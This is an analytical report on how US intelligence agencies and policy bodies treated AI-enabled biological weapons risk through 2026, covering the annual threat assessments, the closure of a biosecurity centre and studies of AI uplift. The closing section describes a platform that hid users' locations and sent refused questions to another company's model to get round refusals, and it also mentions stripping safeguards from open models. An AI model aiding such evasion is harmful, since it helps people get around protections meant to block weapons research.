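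This is an explicit intelligence judgement on AI-biology convergence, and it describes a present effect. It is modest, though, since Kruse did not name a tool or an adversary or estimate the size of the improvement, and "dual-use capabilities" include the ability to make medicines. Because anyone can download open-source tools, an analyst could reach this judgement from public information, without secret reports of weapons scientists using them.

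The Washington Times (2026) reported on 22 April that Kruse's successor, James Adams, had given Congress his written testimony the previous Thursday, a month after the ATA came out. Adams (2026) repeated Kruse's sentence on AI tools almost word for word, changing "since last year" to "since 2024". Kruse was writing in 2025, so both phrases refer to 2024. The agency may have counted more tools by the time Adams testified, but the sentence doesn't show this, so the repetition adds little evidence.

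The sentence on weapons changed much more. Kruse had described a potential, but Adams described what governments were doing. He wrote that adversaries "are also using dual-use biotechnologies to develop military applications" and, like Kruse, included biological and chemical weapons among those applications. Adams no longer mentioned AI in that sentence. He discussed it in the previous one, where he judged that AI "almost certainly" will be the most influential technology in future warfare and gave examples such as electronic warfare, swarms of robots and logistics.

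Adams wrote that adversaries are using biotechnology to develop biological weapons and that AI tools improve their capabilities. He did not say that they are using AI to develop the weapons. He also wrote that scientific cooperation between adversaries could advance their technical skills.

His judgement concerns biological AI tools, so it is not evidence that chatbots let untrained people make weapons. The focus on these tools fits an agency that mainly studies foreign militaries, and it agrees with MITRE's view in 2024 that skilled users stood to gain most. Both directors wrote that commercial breakthroughs can help "nonstate actors" to benefit militarily, but they were referring to advanced technology in general. Adams gave drones and robotic systems as examples of military technology that would spread.

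In his chapter on health, Adams explained the risk of a released pathogen without reference to AI. He thought that accidents and intentional releases "may be increasing" because more laboratories around the world are doing dangerous research without proper oversight. A year earlier, Kruse had been firmer about accidents, writing that the growth in such laboratories "has increased" the risk. He had also warned that people who wished to do harm could divert pathogens from poorly secured laboratories.

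### Homeland Security and the FBI

The Department of Homeland Security made some of the clearest official statements on AI and CBRN weapons in 2023 and 2024, but then stopped publishing its annual threat assessment. *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (The Independent, March 2026) reported that the last edition dated from 2024, under President Biden. The department told The Washington Post that it was still passing intelligence to local officials. The Independent described experts as baffled by the public silence during a war with Iran.

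The department's analysts had apparently drafted a 2026 edition. Klippenstein's *Leaked Doc* describes a draft marked "For Official Use Only" and reports that it focused on domestic terrorism by American citizens. The department never released the draft, so it is not an official position. The lack of a published 2026 edition is also not evidence that the department's intelligence office had changed its view of AI.

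The FBI publicly emphasized familiar kinds of terrorism. The bureau assessed in testimony to a House hearing on threats to the homeland that international terrorists still pose one of the greatest and most immediate threats, according to an excerpt quoted by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. It noted that some of them live in the United States and are inspired by foreign groups without taking individual orders from them. The passage describes how they become radicalized and does not discuss what weapons they might be able to make.

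Fewer people were available to study the problem. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate homeland security committee report sharply critical of the administration, found that the Justice Department and the FBI had lost more than 15,000 employees. It also accused the administration of moving staff from counterterrorism to other work. The figure covers all kinds of jobs, so it does not show how many biological weapons specialists left.

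### Why the annual reports left it out

The agencies have not explained why they did not mention AI and biological weapons together. The reuse of old text and a focus on governments explain the omission better than secrecy or a short time frame does.

Both editions could have included a sentence on AI and biology without departing from their scope. They concentrate on threats "primarily during the next year", but the introduction to each also allows for threats that early attention might keep from growing. In 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community forecast the number of missiles able to reach the United States in 2035. It also gave a whole section to quantum computers, including a code-breaking machine that no country has built and whose arrival it could not date.

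Secrecy is no better an explanation for the lack of any general statement. The Defense Intelligence Agency published one in May 2025, ten months before the 2026 ATA, so the basic judgement was not classified. Details such as the name of a foreign institute or of the source who reported on it could still be classified.

The administration's priorities clearly influenced the reports' content. The 2026 edition opens with the border, drugs and migration. In 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community described AI-generated Chinese news presenters and Russian deepfakes, but a year later the agencies left out AI-made disinformation, although it had not stopped. The ATA could therefore drop an AI danger while the evidence for it remained strong, which makes the omission of biology less informative than it first appears. But priorities cannot be the main cause of that omission, because the agencies had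 not linked AI with biological weapons in 2024 either, under a different president and director. Priorities more plausibly explain why the agencies dropped the chemical phrase and the passage on terrorists.

The focus on states has the most support in the text. Every specific judgement about chemical and biological weapons in the two editions concerns a government. This explains the absence of the claim about lower barriers, which is mostly about individuals and small groups. It does not explain why the 2026 sentence on novel biological threats omits AI, since Kruse and Adams were also writing about adversary states and did mention it. The more likely reason for that omission is habit, as the drafters reused a list of four technologies that they had settled on by early 2023, when chatbots were only beginning to attract public attention.

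Lack of evidence about intent could also matter, but only for terrorists, because the agencies had no doubt that some governments want these weapons. They wrote that Iran, before the war of 2026, had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive use. The terrorists they described used simpler means, like the 16-year-old who rammed a police car in New Jersey and tried to stab the officer. If the agencies had known of a group using AI to seek a pathogen, they would probably have mentioned it, as Gabbard did the extortion case. But they admitted that technologies with peaceful uses make weapons programmes harder to detect, so the absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring.

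Finally, the other agencies may not have shared the Defense Intelligence Agency's view, or may have thought it too minor to include. They could have published it under that agency's name, as they did in 2025 with the CIA's new judgement that research-related causes of Covid were more likely than natural ones. The CIA had been undecided a year before. They did not do the same for the judgement on AI tools for biology, which remains the position of one agency.

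## 2025 to 2026: the biosecurity centre is closed and its work reassigned

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was breaking up the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center (NCBC), which had coordinated intelligence on biological threats since 2022. Congress ordered its closure that December and left its duties with the director. No single office has replaced it. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) and another part of the director's office were to take over its main functions. A Commerce Department centre outside the intelligence community tests AI models for biological risk.

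### ODNI 2.0

Gabbard announced the plan, "ODNI 2.0", on 20 August. In ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she promised to shrink the office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff* cites a letter giving 23 September as the last working day for employees in the coming round of cuts.

The NCBC was one of three centres that ODNI called redundant. The other two dealt with cyber threats and with foreign attempts to influence Americans. ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year on the NCBC and $17 million on the other two combined. It planned to move the centres' "core functions and expertise" to the NIC and to Mission Integration, the directorate that coordinates the agencies' work by region and subject. The size of the NCBC saving suggests that some of its people or contracts did not move with the functions, but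 ODNI did not say how many.

Gabbard also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC's long-range forecasting staff, which wrote the *Global Trends* report every four years. ODNI accused officials of using the group to push a partisan agenda and said that a draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards of analysis. ODNI's fact sheet quoted nothing from the draft, so its readers cannot judge the accusation. Gabbard also told ODNI's research agency to focus on near-term problems rather than long-term concepts.

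These two changes could affect assessments of AI and biological weapons as much as the loss of the NCBC. Many warnings concern what AI may make possible in several years. The agencies still make some long-range forecasts but no longer have a staff whose main job is to look that far ahead across all subjects.

### Did the centre duplicate other work?

ODNI gave two reasons for breaking up the NCBC. It said staff at the NIC already monitored intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also said that Congress had added biology to the centre's name during the pandemic, and that it had since "become apparent" that acting on global health issues fell well outside ODNI's core mission.

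The first reason is convincing for analysis. The NIC drafts the ATA, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has a medical intelligence centre that follows disease abroad. Congress had already removed analysis from the NCBC's legal duties in December 2024, before President Trump returned to office. The closure also cannot explain why the ATAs say so little about AI and biology. The NCBC was fully operating when the agencies wrote the 2023 and 2024 editions, and neither edition linked AI with biological weapons.

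ODNI's Mission Integration directorate could coordinate the search for missing intelligence on biology, but ODNI did not claim that anyone there was already doing so. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), devotes a chapter to working out who is responsible for a biological attack, which depends on such coordination. Laboratory evidence may show what the agent is, but investigators would probably also need intelligence from several agencies to identify the attacker.

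ODNI's second reason does not fit the NCBC's legal duties well. Congress had put the centre in charge of intelligence on foreign biological threats, which is different from running health programmes. The centre may have taken on public health work in practice, but ODNI gave no example.

Congress, too, treated biology as part of ODNI's mission. When it ordered the closure, it told the director to "lead integration and mission management" of all intelligence activities on biosecurity and foreign biological threats, the same words it had used for the centre. The amended law, set out in the U.S. Code, requires more of the director on biology than on weapons of mass destruction in general, where the director need only "support efforts to" stop their spread. Congress also deleted the requirement for a "primary organization" to integrate the intelligence, so it evidently thought the work was necessary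 but did not need a separate office.

Critics mainly argue that no one now has full-time responsibility for biological threats. Congress abolished the post of NCBC director, who had been the principal adviser on those threats. Other laws that mention the post now refer to the Director of National Intelligence, who cannot give biology much attention, particularly because the current director, Jay Clayton, also runs AI policy at the White House.

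The argument is easy to overstate, because the NCBC's director was also responsible for nuclear and chemical weapons and never worked on biology full-time. The NIC and Mission Integration may well employ specialists who do. The more serious loss is a senior official with authority across the agencies and enough time to use it.

Closing the centre also removed a sponsor of outside research, though this is a smaller loss. The NCBC had paid for MITRE's 2024 study of AI and biotechnology, which recommended yearly updates. Either of the offices that took over the centre's work could commission a new edition, but neither was set up mainly to study biology.

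A month after the deadline for closing the NCBC, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed an AI threat fusion centre, which would pool information from several organisations. Hersman started from the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, so the centre would organise its work around a technology rather than a type of weapon. That might suit AI-biology convergence, which technology analysts and weapons analysts can both miss. But it would also create another specialised centre of the kind Gabbard had just abolished as redundant.

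### Why some sources say 2025 and others 2026

The NCBC has several possible closing dates because Gabbard could shrink the centre on her own authority but could not abolish it. The law required ODNI to have such a centre until Congress changed that requirement in section 6404 of Public Law 119-60.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Gabbard announces that other parts of ODNI will absorb the centre's functions |
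| 23 September 2025 | Last working day for ODNI employees in that round of cuts |
| 18 December 2025 | Public Law 119-60 orders the director to close the centre within 180 days |
| 24 April 2026 | Intelligence Online reports that the centre is in its last weeks |
| 16 June 2026 | The 180 days end, and the amended law takes effect |

The better date for the NCBC's legal end is 2026, because the centre still existed in April of that year. The decision to close it came in 2025, and much of the loss of staff probably did too. Some writers may date the closure itself to 2025, either because NOTUS reported that August that the centre "will be dissolved" or because the law dates from that year.

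When the agencies finished the 2026 ATA in March, the NCBC still existed in law but was preparing to close, and probably had fewer staff than a year earlier. It may still have contributed to that edition, though perhaps not at full strength.

### New priorities in 2026

The agencies were reorganising their work on biotechnology before the NCBC closed. In April, Intelligence Online, a French publication that covers spy agencies, reported in *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) that they had begun changes to strengthen coverage of biological and biotechnological threats. It said biotechnology was a priority for them because of China's rapid progress. In late March, Chris Klomp, a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services, had called biotechnology a national security issue, particularly with regard to China.

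This weakens any claim that the government abandoned the subject. But tracking China's progress in biotechnology is a broader task than watching for weapons, since it includes commercial drugs, genetic data and manufacturing. A reorganisation focused on China may also do little to reveal whether AI is helping a terrorist group or a lone attacker.

On 12 June, four days before the deadline for closing the NCBC, Gabbard said in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) that the United States had funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. She said that powerful people had hidden this from the public and that many of the laboratories had worked with hazardous pathogens. She also said that some had done "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, but she did not mention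 AI.

Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, attacked the release. The declassified evidence was four slides, none of them from a finished intelligence product. They included a draft memo with unresolved margin comments and a map that the newsletter called "grossly inaccurate". The newsletter also wrote that two of the slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing, and that Gabbard's claims echoed Russia's justification for invading Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied her claims.

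The release is therefore best read as a statement by the director. It describes only one agency judgement, which is narrower than the headline. The intelligence community had earlier warned that a US-funded laboratory in Ukraine "likely" held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack, seizure or damage. The warning raises a safety concern in a war zone but is not evidence of a hidden weapons programme.

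Pandora Report added that Gabbard had dismantled the NCBC despite her professed concern about biological threats, and had stayed silent about Russia's modernisation of its chemical and biological weapons programmes. The charge of silence is too strong if it includes the reports she presented to Congress, because the agencies stated in the 2025 ATA that Russian institutes were still developing such weapons.

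But the criticism of her priorities has some merit. ODNI said in the release that Gabbard had directed the intelligence community to collect more information on the foreign laboratories, and that this was already producing details of clinical trials there. Ten months earlier, her office had justified breaking up the NCBC partly by arguing that global health was outside its mission. She could reply that dangerous pathogens in poorly protected laboratories are a proper subject for intelligence, but so were the foreign biological threats that Congress had assigned to the centre.

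### The White House begins to rebuild

The White House had lost its own biosecurity specialists by then. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried on 17 August, reported that as many as 30 people had worked on biosecurity there by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Former officials told the reporters that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full time. A few temporary staff filled in, including a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The story also reported that reorganisations had broken up the parts of ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for biological threats.

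The clearest evidence for the "nobody full time" argument therefore concerns the White House, which makes policy, and not the intelligence agencies. It comes mostly from anonymous former officials, though public staffing figures fit their account. SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news item from July, reports that the office has two employees, compared with 15 in 2024.

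There were modest signs of rebuilding. The administration had revived the pandemic office in the spring as Ebola spread in Africa, and it was planning an initiative that involved the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had recently held briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. A White House official told the reporters that the commitment to addressing the risks of AI and biology was "clear and ongoing", but did not answer questions about the staffing changes.

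According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, attitudes had begun to shift in the spring, when new AI models proved able to break into computer networks. AI companies were also saying that their models were becoming more capable in biology. The Inquirer mentions no new intelligence assessment as a reason for the change. A classified warning could have contributed, but the known reasons were the demonstrated danger of AI hacking and what the companies said about their models.

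The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, responded to the story with a more balanced commentary, *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*. The commentary pointed out that presidents have organised this work in different ways for a century, so a reorganisation is not in itself evidence of lower preparedness. It said that moving pandemic work into the National Security Council could even help, because other biodefence work was already there. But it concluded that the staff cuts had gone too far, and it recommended that the president make biological threats a priority so that the intelligence agencies would devote more resources to them.

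### Who tests AI models for biological risk

The main civilian AI tester is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. But he kept national security testing among the centre's tasks.

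Trump confirmed that role a month later in his AI Action Plan, a list of federal policies on AI. He acknowledged there that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", as quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. This was a policy statement, not an intelligence judgement, but it shows that the administration accepted the link between AI and biological weapons eight months before the agencies left it out of the 2026 ATA.

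The plan's biosecurity section gave the government three tasks, two of which concerned companies that make DNA to order. These companies are an obvious place for a check because a dangerous sequence designed on a computer can't cause harm until someone makes the DNA.

- **Screening.** Institutions that receive federal research money must buy only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer.
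- **Sharing data.** The government and industry must find a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains the loophole: a customer can split a dangerous sequence between several suppliers, and none of them can tell what the pieces will make together.
- **Testing models.** CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions must build tests of AI models for national security risks and keep them up to date.

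Trump had asked for a revised screening policy by August 2025, but the White House did not publish it until 5 November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that NIST must now write the standards and test methods for suppliers. Suppliers and their customers must comply, but developers of AI models do not necessarily have to.

A separate policy from July 2026 restricts dangerous research on pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasised the policy's attention to AI, but its practical reach is limited. The policy covers plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design such an agent, unless a country or organisation of concern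 is involved.

CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies. CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, then took the announcement down. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from that month, says a task force called TRAINS would carry out the tests, which would cover biosecurity, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The article calls the group new, but the Commerce Department had announced a task force of that name in November 2024 that included the National Security Agency.

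That membership gives CAISI a working link to at least one intelligence agency, though one that specialises in intercepted communications and cyber security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page under its latest name, says that the centre will coordinate with the intelligence community to develop and conduct tests. This coordination could range from sharing a laboratory to meeting occasionally, and NIST does not mention any right to see intelligence reports. It describes the centre's own role as leading "unclassified evaluations".

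In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). That summary describes no equivalent for biology. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Commerce Department would not answer questions about CAISI's "lack of a role" in the order. An expert named Horowitz told the newsletter that AI companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", and that the government therefore needs to be able to test their models itself.

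By late October 2026 the centre had its present name, CAISSI, in which "Super Intelligence" replaces "AI", but its duties are almost the same as those Lutnick gave it in June 2025. On 28 October its research partnership with the testing company Scale AI, which dated from February 2025, produced its first result. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI said the government had chosen chemistry as the first subject.

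The centre is still working out how to measure uplift. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluations until 22 February 2027, three weeks after the legal deadline for the next ATA. The ATA's drafters will therefore probably have to finish without a final federal guide to the measurement most relevant to the claim about lower barriers.

CAISSI can test whether a model gives useful help, but an intelligence assessment must also consider whether a hostile group is seeking that help, which is a job for the intelligence agencies. Under the amended law, the director is now responsible for coordinating their work on biological threats. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in October, argued that the government must start rebuilding its expertise at once. One Senate bill, S. 4363, would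 require the next federal biodefence threat assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it first.

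## What tests of AI models showed, set beside the official wording

In January 2024, two studies found little or no evidence that chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. In April 2025, a model outscored nearly all the specialists who took a test of practical virology. Researchers have had more trouble showing that AI helps beginners do laboratory work. In the largest public trial, only 9 of 153 beginners finished the main tasks, and AI made no clear difference.

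Based on this evidence, an analyst could have defended saying nothing about AI and biological weapons in early 2024 and, from the middle of 2025, saying in careful terms that AI "could" help people make them. By 2026 the evidence justified "probably" for some narrow claims about the help AI gives, but not for the claim that AI enables untrained people to make a weapon.

### January 2024: two studies of planning

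Both studies compared people who could use an AI model with people who had only the internet. The participants wrote plans or answers and did no laboratory work.

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to play attackers. Walsh (2024), in a critique for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a design with 15 teams of three people and four scenarios, in which everyone had the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Evaluators scored the plans and thought none likely to succeed. Access to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the scores, meaning chance could plausibly explain the gaps. RAND, which published the study, summarised it as finding that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

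That summary is stronger than the study's design supports. Only four of these teams used each chatbot, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. Some teams also struggled to get past the chatbots' refusals, so their scores partly reflect the safeguards. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had access to a chatbot.

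OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people and had them work alone. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use the company's GPT-4 model as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions in about three hours, and the graders did not know who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

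OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain doesn't prove that experts benefit more. The company called the result "at most a mild uplift". Critics objected to OpenAI's use of a statistical correction that set a stricter standard, and Walsh reports that the gains would have been statistically significant without it. Participants also found dangerous information on the internet more easily than OpenAI had expected, so the small difference between the groups may reflect how much was already available online.

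The 2024 ATA used information available up to 22 January, nine days before OpenAI published. At that point there was little public evidence on AI and biology, and most of it was negative. It was defensible for the agencies to say nothing on the subject or to say what later models "could" do, but saying "probably" would have gone against the only measurements anyone had.

### 2025: the experts' test and the companies' precautions

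The evidence had changed only slightly by the time the agencies published the next ATA in March 2025. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, had been testing since July 2024 how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its model helped novices write slightly better plans, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. An agency could say nothing about AI and biology that month without contradicting the published results.

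This changed within weeks. In April, researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise during experiments. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of the experts who took it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that the questions draw on knowledge that virologists consider rare. The result weakened one argument for reassurance, that practical laboratory know-how is hard to put into writing, because a model had apparently learned some of it from text.

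The companies then changed how they released their models. Bengio and colleagues describe three decisions:

- **Anthropic** released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger security against theft and with limits aimed at misuse for CBRN weapons. Its tests had not established that the model had reached the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would.
- **OpenAI** did much the same that summer with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It could not rule out that they might help novices make biological weapons, though it had no "definitive evidence" that they would.
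- **Google DeepMind** added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model's technical knowledge set off the company's early warning for CBRN risks.

"Cannot rule out", like "could", gives no probability. Doubt was reason enough to act under these companies' written rules, but an intelligence analyst has to estimate how likely something is, and could not have turned the companies' doubt into "probably" without inventing a number.

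In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, people who used AI without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. From mid-2025, an analyst therefore had good grounds to write that general-purpose models could help people without advanced training plan such work, but that nobody yet knew whether the help would carry over to a laboratory. The Defense Intelligence Agency's statement to Congress in May 2025 concerned biological AI tools, so the chatbot tests neither supported nor undermined it.

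### 2026: beginners in a real laboratory

Two major publications came out in February 2026, before the 14 March cutoff for information in that year's ATA. One was the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report found that AI models matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that AI could lower the barriers of expertise that had kept some people from developing such weapons. It also found that "substantial uncertainty" remained about the effect on actual risk.

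They reported that researchers had used a biological AI tool to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria. In one survey, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. AI agents, which are general-purpose models that carry out tasks by themselves, could also operate some of these tools for people who lacked the skill.

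Bengio and colleagues said that larger studies were needed to confirm how much AI helps people. The largest study so far appeared the same month. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people from around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

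The goals simulated parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
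| Kept a culture of human cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The models often gave participants wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

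There were still signs of some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, and a figure below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

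The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in the summer of 2025, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. So few people finished that the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Earlier hands-on trials were much smaller. One, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), tested ten people and found a slight benefit that was not statistically significant.

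An analyst could have drawn a fairly precise judgement from these numbers. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI gives beginners at least some help with a typical task of this kind at 85.5 percent, which is "very likely" on the intelligence community's scale. The analyst would have had to add, in a separate sentence, that confidence was low or moderate, because the researchers devised the analysis after the trial. "Some help" could also mean very little help. In March 2026 the agencies had enough evidence to write a measured sentence about AI and biology, but they did not publish one.

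### The newest results

Results for experts became more worrying during 2026. In the technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic described a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned work relevant to a catastrophic attack. Those with an AI model scored 64 percent, against 37 percent for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

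*CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's risk assessments, reports that Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the company's threshold for seriously helping people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, but that Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe "very low but not negligible". The two statements are compatible, since a capable model behind good safeguards may add little danger. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic had gone in about a year from being unable to rule out such help to thinking it likely. This is a company's judgment of its own model, not a laboratory result, and it concerns a version that ordinary users could not simply ask for dangerous help.

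By September, Anthropic was also unsure whether its models could help skilled users do dangerous research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help an expert with such work, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". The company therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

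Tests of one system at a time may also miss what several can do together. The Frontier Model Forum's July brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that testers miss when they examine either alone. The federal testing centre's newest result, the set of chemistry questions from October 2026, does not address this problem. It measures what a model knows and gives little evidence of how much a person can do with it.

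By December 2026 an analyst could reasonably have written that the best models probably help trained biologists plan dangerous work. "Could" was still the right word for whether they help untrained people make a weapon. The largest laboratory trial had tested models from the middle of 2025, which newer models had since overtaken several times. Its reassuring result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but there is still no evidence that beginners can now succeed.

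### Three gaps between a score and a threat

An AI model that scores well on a test poses a threat only if someone wants to build a biological weapon and can turn the model's answers into laboratory work, and that work into a usable weapon.

The contrast between 2025's virology test and the laboratory trial is the best measure of the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also tested novices on eight sets of written biology questions. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert benchmark. But the same novices did worse than the AI models working alone, so they evidently spoiled or ignored some good answers. Such mistakes are more serious in a laboratory, because a beginner may not notice that advice is wrong until days of work have failed. The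 gap may narrow as users become more skilled with AI and as agents take over more of the work. Bengio and colleagues report that agents can already operate some laboratory equipment.

**From laboratory work to a usable weapon.** Someone who has made a dangerous agent still has to produce enough of it, keep it stable and spread it. Hong and colleagues did not test any of this, and their participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to carry a single project from start to finish. OpenAI's 2024 study did include written questions about the later stages, but a good written answer does not show that someone could build a working device. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, makes a similar distinction between designing a pathogen and making one, which takes synthetic DNA, equipment and a real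 laboratory. In October 2026 Panjabi thought that AI had "not yet dissolved those barriers".

Researchers can hardly study this gap openly. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic experiment might break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could help an attacker. Scientists therefore use harmless substitutes. Most public knowledge of the later stages comes from old state programmes, such as Iraq's and the Soviet Union's, whose staff had no AI.

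Tests of a model cannot show whether anyone wants to use it for an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) argues that biological tools have so many legitimate uses that using one is almost no evidence of a person's purpose. Even the user may not know what the work is for. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their research was basic or defensive.

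Intelligence agencies are best placed to fill this last gap. They can recruit sources, intercept communications, and follow money and equipment, which together may reveal a plan that looks innocent in a chatbot conversation. They can also compare a foreign institute's work with what they know of that country's military. Bengio and colleagues note that data on how states use AI in this field is often classified, so the agencies probably know more about it than anyone who has published.

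The government also has an advantage on the middle gap, though more through national laboratories that can do secret work under legal supervision than through the intelligence agencies. Companies are better placed to measure the gap between answers and laboratory work, since they can switch off a model's safeguards, pay for trials and see what their customers ask. But they can't see what happens when somebody downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a private computer, which someone planning an attack would have good reason to do.

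### Who has tried to use AI this way

In March 2024 Walsh wrote that there were no reported cases of anyone misusing biology with the help of AI. Anthropic published the first detailed cases in September 2026. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld the countries and institutions.

In the most troubling case, a grant application proposed work at a military research institute to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. Its investigators then found that the application had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not sell its models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's operators disguised their users' locations and, when Claude refused a question, sent it to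 a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operators returned within days. Claude later helped edit reports of the same research, which had evidently gone beyond a proposal.

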